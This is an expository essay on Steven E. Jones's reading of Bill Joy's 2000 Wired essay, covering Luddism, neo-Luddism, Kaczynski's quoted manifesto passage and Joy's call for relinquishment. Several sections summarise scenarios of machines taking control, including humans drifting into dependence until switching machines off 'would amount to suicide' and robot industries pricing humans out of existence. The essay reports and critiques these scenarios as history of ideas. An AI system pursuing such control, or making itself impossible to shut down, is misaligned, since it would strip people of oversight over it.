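# Steven E. Jones on Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"

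## Jones's book and Joy's essay

In the spring of 2000, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published a long essay in Wired magazine, *Why the future doesn't need us*. He warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building devices from single atoms and molecules) could end humanity, and he asked scientists to give up some of the research. The literary scholar Steven E. Jones discussed the essay over about four pages of *Against Technology* (2006), a book on how the English machine-breakers of the 1810s came to stand for a modern distrust of technology. Jones read the essay as the story of a conversion and as a kind of neo-Luddism by a man who feared the word "Luddite".

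Jones taught English at Loyola University Chicago when he wrote the book. He spent 28 years there, according to the University of South Florida's page *Steven Jones*, then held a chair at South Florida from 2016 to 2021 and has since retired. (The "Steven E. Jones" on Wikipedia is a different man, a physicist.) His field is British literature of the Romantic period, when the Luddite riots took place, and he edited the Keats-Shelley Journal from 1993 to 2004. Much of his work is also in digital humanities, the use of computers to edit and study texts.

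Jones calls himself an English professor and not a historian, so his book examines what later people say the Luddites did, and why they say it, rather than trying to establish what the Luddites did. He treats a mistake about the past as evidence about whoever makes it. He reads Joy's essay in much the same way, asking what fears it expresses without testing its forecasts about robots and microbes.

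### Luddites and neo-Luddites

The historical Luddites were skilled textile workers. Their name seems to have first appeared in print in December 1811, when a Nottingham newspaper reported on protesting stocking-knitters who claimed to follow a "General Ludd", a leader they had almost certainly invented. During 1812 the movement spread to workers in Lancashire and to the croppers of Yorkshire, who finished woollen cloth by trimming its surface. At night they took sledgehammers to the particular machines that put them out of work and made inferior cloth. Workers had long wrecked employers' property as a way of bargaining. As Jones points out, the Luddites did not oppose machinery in general, since they ran large, complicated machines themselves and were defending a living that depended on them. They wrote threatening letters and ballads, but little that could be called philosophy. The authorities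 hanged some of them and transported others, and the movement ended after a brief return in 1816 and 1817.

The neo-Luddites of the 1990s were writers and activists, and neo-Luddism was especially popular in America. The psychologist Chellis Glendinning published notes toward a neo-Luddite manifesto in Utne Reader magazine in March 1990. Kirkpatrick Sale followed in 1995 with Rebels Against the Future, a book about the Luddites and their supposed heirs, and he opened his public readings by smashing a computer with a sledgehammer. In April 1996 sympathizers met in Ohio for a "Second Luddite Congress", although the first congress was fictitious.

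Jones thinks the Luddites and neo-Luddites have little in common beyond the name. The Luddites acted together against unfair practices in their own trade, whereas neo-Luddism is a personal philosophy that opposes technology as an abstract force. Its followers tend to be middle-class "knowledge workers", who handle information for a living, and they are fighting over culture more than wages. Jones quotes the writer Edward Tenner, who contrasted "the indignation of nineteenth century producers" with "the irritation of late-twentieth-century consumers".

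Jones thinks the internet boom produced neo-Luddite philosophy. In his view, investors believed in autonomous technology, the idea that technology is a single force that develops by its own momentum and that nobody can control or stop. The neo-Luddites believed in the same force, but they dreaded the future that technology's promoters expected to be pleasant.

Tenner's line is perhaps a little too neat. Glendinning wrote about protecting livelihoods and communities, which is more than irritation. Jones concedes one real link across the two centuries: some Luddites saw their machine-breaking as part of a fight against laissez-faire economics, much as the protesters of the 1990s attacked global free trade. Joy doesn't fit Tenner's contrast either. He designed processors and software for a living, so he was neither a worker losing a trade nor a customer tired of his gadgets. If he belongs among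 the neo-Luddites, it is for his ideas. Some of them took him for an ally. At a New York teach-in on technology and globalization in February 2001, the writer Stephanie Mills cited his essay and joined his call to give up certain technologies.

Jones sets out his own position on pages 14 to 15. He says he is "not a Luddite", though he shares some of his neo-Luddite friends' politics and gets their jokes. He describes himself as ambivalent, and on most days hopefully so, and admits that his career gives him a stake in a favorable view of computers. He sees every technology as a human system with owners, operators and programmers, not as part of a monolithic "Technology" that a person must be for or against. He thinks the questions worth asking are who controls a technology and to what end. He would rather re-engineer particular technologies than renounce technology as a whole. His model is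 a great-grandfather in Oklahoma who organized coal miners against the mine owners and kept half-assembled washing machines in his shed.

Critics received the thesis well. McKusick (2007), also a scholar of English literature, called the book "magisterial" in *Steven E. Jones. Against Technology*. He accepted its central point, that a "vast historical gulf" separates the neo-Luddites from the workers whose name they took, though he gave the continuities more room than some readers might. Scott (2007), in the International Journal of Communication, listed what the two groups share, a radical anticapitalism and a talent for publicity, and then a longer list of differences, ending with whom they see as the enemy. He thought Jones made the subject somewhat less heated by showing how people build up myths about demonic technology.

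In *Against Technology*, a review for Physics Today, the physicist Robert Park (2007) found Jones's discussion of poems and films more interesting than technologists' usual defense of technology, which adds up benefits and drawbacks without easing the public's anxieties. He also said that population growth has made it impossible to return to a simpler world. Yet his opening paragraph has the machine-breakers toiling in William Blake's "dark Satanic mills", which repeats the mythical mixture of Luddites and Romantic poetry that Jones spends a chapter untangling.

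None of these reviewers disputed the contrast between the two groups or discussed Joy. A critic in American Scientist, reviewing a book by Nicols Fox, drew a similar distinction between a line of protest against machines that take work away and a line of general technophobia. The historical half of the thesis seems sound, but whether Joy's essay belongs to the technophobic line depends on what he argued.

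### Joy's argument

Joy wrote with unusual authority, having produced the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, helped to create the Java programming language and co-designed three families of microprocessor. Karin (2000), the director of a supercomputing partnership, noted in a reply that July that Joy had also co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee. By his own account, Joy began to worry in the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people would become robots or fuse with them. Kurzweil also gave him part of a forthcoming book, and the passage Joy found most troubling turned out to be by the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski.

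Joy's argument starts from the ability of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (which he abbreviates as GNR, with robotics including artificial intelligence) to create products that can copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, he writes, but "one bot can become many". He knew a mild form of the problem from computer networks, where messages that multiply out of control can at worst disable a machine or bring down a network. An engineered microbe or a tiny self-copying device would multiply in the physical world, and nobody could switch it off.

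He then compares GNR with the weapons of the twentieth century. A government needed rare materials and closely guarded information to build a nuclear bomb, and chemical and biological weapons programs also tended to need large-scale activities. Those requirements kept the number of dangerous actors small and meant that most of the work took place in government laboratories, for military ends. Companies, by contrast, were developing GNR for profit in the open market. Joy expected that individuals or small groups would be able to misuse it without large plants or scarce raw materials, because they would need only knowledge, which people can copy freely.

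Joy calls the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". The phrase combines two separable claims, that more people will be able to start a catastrophe and that a small start is enough because the agent copies itself. A lone attacker would do limited harm if the agent could not copy itself. If access did not widen, the danger would stay with a few states, roughly where it was during the Cold War.

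His examples come from genetics and nanotechnology. In genetics, he fears what he calls a White Plague, after Frank Herbert's novel about a molecular biologist who goes mad with grief and releases a selective disease, though he adds that an army or an accident could also release one. In nanotechnology, the standard fear is "gray goo". The engineer Eric Drexler had imagined assemblers, molecular machines that build things atom by atom, and had warned that tough artificial bacteria might spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days. A laboratory accident could cause this without anyone intending harm.

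Joy's argument about robots begins instead with computing power. Chips had improved exponentially for decades, a trend known as Moore's law. Until 1999, he expected physical limits to slow it around 2010. Then a physicist friend told him that circuits made from single molecules had become practical, and he extended the trend by another thirty years. He concluded that by 2030 industry would probably build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. A million is about twenty doublings, so he was assuming one every eighteen months. He thought this would be enough power for an intelligent robot, and that it would then be "only a small step" to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself.

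Joy draws his account of what happens next from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec pictured a completely free market in which robot-run industries compete for matter, energy and space, driving prices beyond what people can pay. Humans, "unable to afford the necessities of life", would then die out, as most of South America's marsupials did after better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. Governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output to support people. Joy adds a second possibility, in which people gradually replace their bodies with machines and download their minds into them. He doubts that the result would be human.

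The link from fast hardware to intelligent machines is the weakest part of Joy's argument. He says himself that he never felt he was designing an intelligent machine and that software is fragile, but he does not explain how faster hardware would fix this. Instead, he concludes that engineers who have struggled all their careers to make programs reliable probably overrate their ability to design something far more powerful. That is a fair reason to expect trouble if such machines arrive, but it does not support the claim that they will arrive by 2030.

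The robot argument also doesn't fit well under the heading of knowledge-enabled mass destruction. In Moravec's scenario, humans die out through ordinary competition between large industries, not through an attack by a fanatic with a laboratory. Self-replication is almost all that the two dangers have in common, and a remedy for one might do little about the other.

Joy also expected molecular electronics to mature within the decade, and he thought the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". It had not happened by 2020. He gives no figure of his own for the risk of extinction, but he cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put it at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through" and mentioned that people had always accused him of optimism. Joy remarks that neither estimate includes the many horrible outcomes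 short of extinction.

Much of Joy's essay is closer to Jones's own thinking than one might expect. Joy names three fields, says what they share, and explains why companies are developing them. A reader can accept or reject these claims without believing in Technology as a single force.

### The falling market

On page 37, Jones says that the essay's timing added to the attention it received, though he grants that Joy could not have fully planned the date. Readers had the April issue while technology stocks were falling, and the collapse stayed in the news for months while journalists quoted and interviewed Joy. Jones suggests that the essay served as a "therapeutic airing of anxieties" just as the country's technological optimism gave out.

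The dates support part of this. According to Goldman Sachs, the Nasdaq, a stock index with many technology companies, peaked at 5,048 on March 10, 2000, and had lost 77 percent by October 2002. But the essay was news before anyone could have known that a crash had begun. Garreau (2000), in *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, covered it for the Washington Post on March 12, two days after the peak. *NASDAQ Dive Prompts Dot-Com Crash* (Dinneen and Dinneen, 2023) dates the abrupt end of the boom to the second week of April. Garreau was struck that the warning came from a man who had invented much of the technology. On March 15, in *Bill Joy on the threats of technology*, cisler (2000), a subscriber to the nettime mailing list, recommended the essay for Joy's credentials, since others had said the same before. Jones's point that any defector was news in a business culture that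 used "Luddite" as an insult explains these first reactions better than the crash does. The falling market can help explain the months of interviews that followed.

It explains the writing of the essay less well. Two pages later Jones wonders whether the changed climate "around 2000" made it possible for Joy to voice such fears. Joy dates them to 1998, and he was showing the troubling passages to friends while the boom was still on; the Nasdaq rose 86 percent in 1999. He had not turned against his industry either. According to a news report from the time, reproduced by the policy institute IATP, he also wrote a cheerful cover article on "Digital Wonders" for the March 6 issue of Fortune. He told the reporter that the Fortune piece dealt with short-term matters and the Wired essay with long-term forces that would be harder to control.

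Even where the timing explains the essay's success, it has no bearing on whether Joy was right. A frightened investor may have found relief in reading about gray goo, but whether a synthetic organism could outcompete natural ones is a question for biologists, and the answer does not depend on the Nasdaq. Jones does not claim otherwise. He thinks Joy's anxiety was genuine, and he grants that there is "plenty to worry about" in the unintended consequences of scientific progress, above all for the environment.

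## How Joy came to read Kaczynski, and what Jones makes of it

Joy's essay opens with a chance meeting at George Gilder's Telecosm conference in the autumn of 1998, where he and Ray Kurzweil were both speakers. After their sessions, Joy was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil came over. He and Searle resumed an argument from a panel they had just been on, which Joy had missed. Kurzweil thought that people would turn into robots or merge with them, and Searle said this couldn't happen because a robot couldn't be conscious. Joy had heard such talk before and had dismissed it as science fiction. It unsettled him this time because he respected Kurzweil, who had a record of building the things he imagined.

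Kurzweil then handed Joy part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a forthcoming book in which he foresaw near immortality for people who became one with their machines. Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the risks. The pages headed "The New Luddite Challenge" troubled him most, and he reprints them in Wired before naming their author. He explains that readers of Kurzweil's book learn the author's name only when they turn the page.

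The author was Theodore Kaczynski, once an assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley, who killed three people and wounded 23 with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995. *The Unabomber's Ethics* (Moen, 2019) reports that in 1995 he sent his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, to the New York Times and the Washington Post and threatened to step up the killings unless they published it. They did that September. By the time of the Telecosm conference, he was serving a life sentence.

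### The quoted passage

The passage, paragraphs 172 to 174 of the manifesto, starts by supposing that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can, and that these machines then do all the work. The outcome depends on whether people keep control of the machines or let them make all the decisions.

If machines make all the decisions, Kaczynski thinks nobody can guess the result, except that humanity would be at the machines' mercy. He expects the objection that people would never be foolish enough to hand over power, and replies that machines could gain control without people handing it over or machines seizing it. People would let machines make more and more decisions because machines made better ones. Meanwhile, society would grow so complicated that humans could no longer run it, and eventually switching the machines off "would amount to suicide".

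If humans keep control, Kaczynski expects a tiny elite to hold it. Ordinary people might still control their own cars or computers, but the elite would run the large systems and no longer need anyone else's labor. A ruthless elite might exterminate everybody else, while a humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until most of humanity died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" might look after everyone, supply wholesome hobbies and treat the discontented. Life would then have so little purpose that the elite would have to engineer away people's need for the "power process", Kaczynski's term for setting goals and reaching them by one's own effort. He writes that such people might be happy but would have the status of domestic animals.

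The argument about drift is stronger than the one about the elite. It requires only a long run of choices that each look sensible at the time, without a robot rebellion or a conspiracy. Joy says much the same of GNR, where "individually sensible advances" add up to great danger. The argument about the elite rests on Kaczynski's assertion that a tiny elite controls large systems "just as it is today". He doesn't consider whether elected governments or widespread ownership could spread control of the machines. Yet here he comes closest to the question Jones thinks worth asking, which is who controls a technology and to what end.

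Joy says little about the half of the passage that deals with the elite. He takes the passage to be about unintended consequences, and compares it with the overuse of antibiotics, which bred resistant bacteria, and with the mosquitoes that became resistant to DDT. The comparison suits the drift into dependence on machines, but it doesn't suit an elite that exterminates the masses, because that elite intends the consequence.

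### The conversion story

On pages 37 to 39, under the heading "Bill Joy's Epiphany", Jones compares Joy's opening to the personal anecdotes executives use to begin presentations. He also likens it to an older kind of story, in which reading a text leads to sudden conversion or damnation. He names Augustine, Dante and Rousseau but doesn't tell their stories. In the *Confessions*, Augustine hears a child's voice telling him to take up a book and read, opens Paul's letters and gives up his old life. In Dante's *Inferno*, two lovers blame their sin on a romance they were reading together. Rousseau was walking to Vincennes in 1749 when he read about an academy's prize for an essay on whether the sciences and arts had improved morals. He decided that they hadn't, and the essay made him famous. His story is the closest to Joy's, since he too came away with doubts about progress.

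Jones thinks the passage would not have surprised any regular reader of science fiction. He thinks it shook Joy because of who wrote it and because Joy found it inside Kurzweil's more respectable argument and among industry insiders. Jones calls it "a screed folded inside a prophecy". Joy recognized some truth in Kaczynski's words and, like a convert, had to share the shock. After that, Jones says, the essay reads like a 1950s science fiction film in which the last real human discovers that pod-people have replaced his friends.

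Joy's essay also drew attention because he was a convert from inside the industry. Jones points to its first illustration, a full-page photograph of Joy in black against a black background. WBUR's *The Future of Technology* (2003), a page for a radio interview with Joy, attributed the attention to his standing as "the consummate technology guru". Virginia Postrel, less kindly, put it down to Wired's "genius for publicity" and called Joy "a techno-celebrity of the first order" in *Joy, to the World*, which ran under the line "A techno-celebrity's childish manifesto". WBUR and Postrel disagree about whether Joy deserved the attention, but both support Jones's account of why he received it.

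### Jones's reading against Joy's text

Jones writes that Joy read the manuscript "right there in the bar", but Joy says only that Kurzweil gave it to him there. Joy also doesn't describe how he felt on turning the page, so the "chill" that Jones mentions is Jones's addition. The mistake about the bar matters mainly because Jones counts the "physical setting of the hotel bar" as part of the shock. By Jones's own method it is significant, since it makes Joy's story more like Augustine's, with everything happening in one place at one moment.

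Joy's essay describes a slower change. Joy had told a nanotechnology conference in 1989 that scientists could not ignore the ethics of their work. After reading Kurzweil, he tried the passage out on friends, read more and sought advice. He changed his mind about nanotechnology only in the summer of 1999, when he heard the technical news about molecular circuits. Still, Jones has good evidence for his reading, since Joy himself dates his unease to a single day and says that the conversation in the bar still haunts him.

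Jones is also right that the authorship mattered, though Joy gives a more personal reason. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. Jones doesn't mention Gelernter in his account of the essay. Joy would hand friends Kurzweil's book, let them read the passage and watch them discover who had written it. He arranged his essay to surprise Wired's readers in the same way. Gelernter would have told the newspapers not to publish the manifesto. Joy agrees in a footnote, with some hesitation, so it is a little odd that he reprinted about 600 words of it.

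Joy calls Kaczynski's actions murderous and "criminally insane". He then writes that Kaczynski "is clearly a Luddite, but simply saying this does not dismiss his argument". Joy admits, with difficulty, that he saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". This goes further than saying the passage shocked him, because it claims that part of the argument was sound.

Joy then found a similar idea in the work of Hans Moravec, who, unlike Kaczynski, had never hurt anyone. Moravec predicted that robot industries would price humans out of existence, which struck Joy as "surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's argument". The arguments differ, since humans lose a competition with robots in Moravec's and become dependent on machines in Kaczynski's, but neither requires a robot uprising. Moravec also thought that the main human task of the century would be keeping the robot industries cooperative,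 through laws requiring them to be "nice".

Danny Hillis, who co-founded the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, gave Joy less support. Joy respected Hillis's scientific knowledge more than that of anyone else he knew, and flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with him. Hillis told him that humans would merge with robots gradually and would get used to the changes. He had said in Kurzweil's book that he would take a silicon body if it let him live to 200. People in Kaczynski's passage also lose control by getting used to one change after another, so Hillis's answer is less reassuring than it sounds.

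Jones finds a further hint of religion in the word "penance", which he says Joy used to describe the essay, citing a December 2003 interview in Wired. In that interview, *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, Reiss (2003) introduced the word by asking Joy what his "public penance" was for. Joy answered "Success", and explained that earlier generations had made sacrifices that left him free to be creative, and that the essay was part of giving something back. He had used the phrase himself in Fortune's *Joy After Sun*, but as one of two options, "either public service or public penance".

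So Joy doesn't seem to have been repenting of his inventions. Near the end of the essay he writes that he feels responsible "not for the work I have already done" but for what he might yet do. He didn't keep a convert's zeal either. By the end of 2003 he had written two manuscripts for a follow-up book and was holding off on publishing, though he told Reiss he stood by everything in the essay.

None of this has much bearing on whether Joy was right. Jones's objection that the scenario is familiar from science fiction is about its novelty, and Joy had already answered it. People kept telling him that his worries were "old hat", and he replied that "Knowing is not a rationale for not acting". His case about GNR also doesn't depend on the Kaczynski passage, because it rests on self-replication and easy access to knowledge, neither of which Kaczynski's three paragraphs mention.

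Kaczynski matters more to Joy's case as an example of the danger. After recalling the novel about a man-made plague, Joy remarks, "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist". A clever and murderous man working alone is the kind of person Joy expects to misuse knowledge that can be applied without a factory. Jones doesn't discuss this use of Kaczynski, although it connects the story in the bar to the essay's main argument better than the dystopia does.

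Jones's reading does help in one way to judge the passage itself. The shock of discovering that Kaczynski wrote it can make a paragraph seem deeper than it is. That shock is no reason to accept the reasoning, though his name is no reason to reject it either. Without his name, the argument about drift would probably look just as strong, but the argument about the elite might not.

### "Remember York"

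Jones returns to the episode in his last chapter (pp. 222–224), where he describes how Kurzweil pictured the neo-Luddites of the future. According to Jones, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* includes imaginary e-mail exchanges with a correspondent from the years 2009 to 2099 about a backlash against genetics, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. The moderates form "Remember York" groups, named after the city where the authorities tried Luddites in 1813. The radicals of the "Florence Manifesto Brigade" take their name from Florence, Colorado, the site of Kaczynski's prison, and a manuscript smuggled out of his cell inspires the underground. By 2029 even the Brigade is mostly nonviolent, because sabotage would be futile. By 2099 the Remember York groups, which began as a web discussion group, have joined the posthumans' side and care mainly about individual liberty.

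Jones suggests that Joy had already lived through a version of this. Joy came upon Kaczynski's words, unsigned, in Kurzweil's manuscript, so a "smuggled" text inspired his neo-Luddism. The comparison works as a joke, but newspapers had printed the manifesto three years earlier, and Kurzweil, who quoted it, was not a follower of Kaczynski. Jones also says here that the prospect of humans merging with machines "sparked" Joy's essay. On page 38 he gives that role to the Kaczynski passage, which doesn't describe such a merger. Joy's own account is consistent with both explanations.

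Jones places Ned Ludd and Ted Kaczynski at opposite ends of a continuum of neo-Luddism. Kurzweil's imaginary conversation partner complains that it is unfair to tie the movement to Kaczynski. Kurzweil partly agrees, but thinks the threat of violence is real. The complaint also has some force in Joy's case, because he borrowed a few paragraphs of Kaczynski's diagnosis but not his remedy.

Joy was also more guarded than some other respectable readers. Kirkpatrick Sale, who deplored the murders, told the New York Times that Kaczynski's principal beliefs were "entirely reasonable". Andrew Solomon, in a book on depression, called Kaczynski's insights into the perils of technology sound but his "techniques of communicating", a euphemism for the bombings, disastrous. Jones takes such remarks as a sign that a broader neo-Luddism runs just below the surface of popular culture. Writing after the attacks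 of September 2001, though, he found Kurzweil's Florence Brigade less likely than it might once have seemed.

### Kaczynski on Joy

Kaczynski in turn cited Joy in *Forward to Technological Slavery*, the foreword to his collected writings. The first of its four main points is that technological progress is leading to inevitable disaster. Kaczynski insists that this is "not an eccentric opinion" and names Joy first in support, followed by the astronomer Martin Rees and the judge Richard Posner. He says that none of the three is radical, and argues that Joy and Rees had devoted their lives to technology, so they would hardly fear it without good reason.

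The argument has some force, since people seldom speak against their own trade without reason. But it is partly circular, because Kaczynski presents Joy as an independent witness and doesn't mention that Joy's fears came partly from reading Kaczynski. He admits that Joy, Rees and Posner worry mainly about physical disaster and about machines supplanting people, and he cites other writers on the threat to human dignity. He claims no support from Joy for his second point, that only the collapse of technological civilization can avert the disaster. He knows of no conventionally published writer who has said so explicitly, and he attributes this to timidity.

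The second edition of Kaczynski's *Technological Slavery* also uses Joy's remark about seeing some merit in the reasoning as a blurb in its front matter, but replaces "this single passage" with the bracketed words "Kaczynski's writing". Joy was referring to about 600 words of a 35,000-word manifesto, and the altered quotation applies his remark to everything Kaczynski wrote. In 2003, before that edition appeared, Joy had told Reiss he wished people reading his essay on the web could more easily tell his words from the Unabomber's.

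## Relinquishment and Joy's denial that he is a Luddite

Joy wanted people "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by limiting their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, and he called this relinquishment. He asked for much less than Kaczynski, who wanted technological civilization to collapse.

Joy settled on relinquishment after rejecting two alternatives. The first was to leave Earth and colonize the galaxy. He asked who would take responsibility for the people left behind, and he suspected that the colonists would carry their problems with them. The second was to build shields. Drexler had proposed a kind of nanotechnological immune system to defend the biosphere against escaped replicators, but Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself, much as a real immune system can attack the body. He thought shields against engineered microbes and robots would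 come too late and have side effects as dangerous as the threats themselves.

Joy never lists the knowledge he wants people to give up. He writes that if humanity could agree on what it wanted, "then we might understand what we can and should relinquish", which is a large condition. His examples help a little. Self-replication worries him most, his main concern in genetics is an engineered plague, and he thinks golden rice, a crop with built-in vitamin A, is probably a good thing if its developers take care. A reader could infer from these a rule against building anything that can copy itself and spread. Joy doesn't state such a rule, and some of his critics thought he wanted to give up whole fields of research.

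### Treaties, inspectors and an oath

Joy's favorite precedent is the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons without preconditions. Inventing such weapons takes enormous effort but copying them is easy, so a country that develops them may end up supplying its enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 wrote the choice into international law. Joy contrasts this with the history of nuclear weapons. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the building of the atomic bomb, helped write a proposal to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency. A version of it went to the United Nations in 1946 and failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later.

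Joy expected inspections of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to be harder than nuclear inspections. Nuclear tests are conspicuous, and inspectors can measure radioactivity. Work in the newer fields doesn't divide neatly into military and commercial, so inspectors would have to examine private companies, and computer networks as well as laboratories. He foresaw strong resistance to the loss of privacy and suggested new protections for trade secrets. He also proposed that scientists adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath. They would refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction, as the physicist Hans Bethe had urged, and would report violations "even at high personal cost".

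The precedents are weaker than Joy makes them sound. The biological treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program for years after signing it. The chemical treaty does have inspectors, but nerve gas doesn't reproduce, so a small violation does limited harm. A self-replicating organism from a single undetected laboratory might cause widespread harm.

Jones discusses almost none of this. He says that Joy implies a moderate Luddism of "voluntarily relinquishing only some harmful technologies", but he leaves out the treaties, the inspectors and the oath. On pages 119 and 130 he puts "voluntary relinquishment" in quotation marks, but the adjective isn't Joy's. Joy writes about "enforcing relinquishment". The slip makes the proposal sound less like arms control and more like the sort of personal choice Jones's neo-Luddites make, such as giving up television.

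### The denial

Joy recounts his career in software as proof that "I am not a Luddite". He adds that the Industrial Revolution has immeasurably improved everyone's life. Jones thinks the remark is full of anxiety (p. 39). He agrees that Joy is no Luddite "in any simple sense", but suggests that Joy feared both what technology might do and that resisting it would make him "something shameful: a Luddite".

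Jones gives a second example in an endnote. Joy had seen a New York Times article on golden rice whose headline ended "Unless the Luddites win". His friends Amory and Hunter Lovins had just published their own warning about engineered crops, and he rushed to defend them: "Are Amory and Hunter Lovins Luddites? Certainly not." Jones doesn't mention a third example. Joy's grandmother, a nurse, disapproved of the overuse of antibiotics, and Joy assures his readers that she was not "an enemy of progress".

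Three denials in one essay suggest that the word bothered Joy, but shame is only one explanation. Jones's chapter shows how freely executives used "Luddite" to end an argument. Microsoft's lawyer told a court in 1998 that the government's antitrust case was "a return of the Luddites", and the head of the seed company Monsanto complained in 2000 about the "obvious Luddism" of his opponents. Joy wanted people like these to keep reading, so he had a practical reason to deny the charge early. Jones also denies being a Luddite, and he does not come across as ashamed in his book.

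Jones then argues that the essay is Luddite all the same (p. 40). He takes his definition from Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil believed that industrial prosperity had ended the original movement, but he predicted that Luddism would return in the twenty-first century as a philosophical position against technology, based on judgments about human nature. Jones says Joy's essay is Luddite "in this precise sense" because it expresses anxiety about what it means to be human. Kurzweil also expected the new Luddites to fail for lack of a "viable alternative agenda". In Jones's reading, Joy implies that selective relinquishment could be such an agenda.

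The definition fits parts of the essay well. Joy fears that people who download themselves into machines would no longer be human. He also fears that genetic engineering could split humanity into unequal species and so undermine democracy. Near the end he recommends the Dalai Lama's views on happiness and says "the essence of our humanity" lies in what people care for.

But when Joy turns from these questions to what worries him most about genetics, he calls his concern "narrower" and names the plague. His case for relinquishment rests mainly on the danger of extinction, and he could object to a plague or to gray goo without any view of what makes people human. Kurzweil's definition therefore describes some of Joy's feelings about robots better than his proposal.

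### "I'm not a Luddite, but"

Jones treats Joy's denial as an example of a formula common around 2000, in which a writer disowns Luddism and then raises doubts about technological progress. He mainly compares Joy with Jaron Lanier, a musician and pioneer of virtual reality. Lanier's *One Half a Manifesto* attacked a set of beliefs that he called "cybernetic totalism". According to Jones, these include the beliefs that computers provide the best model for explaining reality and that computer science and biology are merging into something posthuman. Lanier doesn't use the word "Luddite", but he carefully separates himself from any "glum rejection" of technology.

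Other writers were happier to call themselves Luddites. Paulina Borsook, in a book attacking Silicon Valley's libertarianism, declared herself a Luddite "in the true sense of the word", since the original Luddites had been right to worry about their trades. Others denied on Joy's behalf that he was one. John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, wrote one of the first replies to the essay, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They introduced Joy as "No luddite" before disagreeing with him.

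Jones cares more about Lanier's warning than about Lanier's manners. Lanier wrote, "Treating technology as if it were autonomous is the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy." People who believe that nobody can steer a technology stop trying to. Jones agrees, and regards the belief that technology is autonomous as neo-Luddite.

Lanier also disagreed with Joy about the facts. Near the end of Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, he argued that bad software would keep biological engineering expensive, so cheap immortality and "the horrific biological weapons of Bill's scenario" would arrive together or not at all. This contradicts Joy's assumption that knowledge alone would soon be enough for mass destruction. The assumption is odd coming from Joy, who had spent twenty years failing to make computers as reliable as he wanted. But Lanier's argument would stop being reassuring if software improved.

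In *One Half an Argument*, a reply to Lanier on Edge, Kurzweil said the other half of Lanier's manifesto was Lanier's enthusiasm for what computers could do. He said it wasn't always clear that Joy had another half. That is a little unfair to Joy, who had praised the "untold promise" of all three fields and was still designing software.

### Winner, Frankenstein and the teach-in

Jones writes that the political theorist Langdon Winner anticipated Joy's proposal of relinquishment in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) (p. 130). Winner proposed what he called epistemological Luddism, a "method of carefully and deliberately dismantling technologies". He thought that in certain cases people should unplug a technological system, rather than smash it, to learn from doing without it. Jones calls this a form of Luddism "in the head".

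Winner and Joy both wanted people to be able to refuse a technology, but their proposals are otherwise nearly opposites. Winner would switch off an existing technology to gain knowledge, and could presumably switch it on again. Joy would forgo knowledge to keep a technology from being created. He thinks a released replicator could never be switched off, so an experiment like Winner's would be no use against gray goo.

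Jones's comparison with *Frankenstein* is more interesting, though he could take it further. In Mary Shelley's novel, Victor Frankenstein agrees to make a mate for his creature. Halfway through the work, it occurs to him that the pair might have children and that "a race of devils would be propagated upon the earth", threatening the human species, so he tears the unfinished body to pieces. Jones says this act is closer to "voluntary relinquishment" than to anything the historical Luddites did, since Victor is a troubled professional with a philosophical problem rather than an angry worker (p. 119). He admits that he is playing devil's advocate and that his reading relies on a pun, because the Luddites also broke "frames".

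He doesn't point out that Victor fears self-replication. Victor had already made one monster and could accept making a second, but he couldn't accept that they would multiply without him. Joy considers a robot or a microbe worse than a bomb for the same reason. The rest of the scene is less helpful to Joy. Victor can relinquish his science successfully because nobody else knows how to do it, whereas Joy has to persuade every laboratory in the world. And the creature, who has watched through the window, takes revenge by killing the people Victor loves. Jones observes that those murders follow from the decision to stop, not from the technique of reviving corpses.

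Stephanie Mills took up Joy's call for relinquishment before an audience of neo-Luddites at the 2001 teach-in. She opened the first session by describing the signs of a mass extinction of species and regretting how fast new technologies were arriving. "No wonder there are Luddites still among us," she said. She most wanted people to give up nanotechnology and bioengineering (p. 32).

She then introduced Kirkpatrick Sale, who told the audience that they had nothing to lose but the boxes on their desks and in their laps, "Pandora's boxes". Sale meant personal computers, which Joy had spent his life improving. Joy had used the same image a year earlier, but for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, boxes he thought were "almost open". The teach-in could claim Joy as an ally only by ignoring that difference.

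### How well the label fits

Kaczynski would have dismissed relinquishment as a half measure. In paragraph 121 of the manifesto, he calls modern technology "a unified system in which all parts are dependent on one another", so nobody can get rid of the bad parts and keep the good ones. His example is medical progress, which depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on a rich society to pay for the equipment. Jones concludes that Kaczynski's view rules out "selective relinquishments" (p. 224).

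Joy's plan is meant to keep the good parts of technology. He names three fields, identifies the property that makes them dangerous, and approves of golden rice. This is close to the attention to specific technologies that Jones asks of a critic. In this one respect Joy resembles the original Luddites, who broke certain machines and kept working with others, although they were defending their trade and his was thriving.

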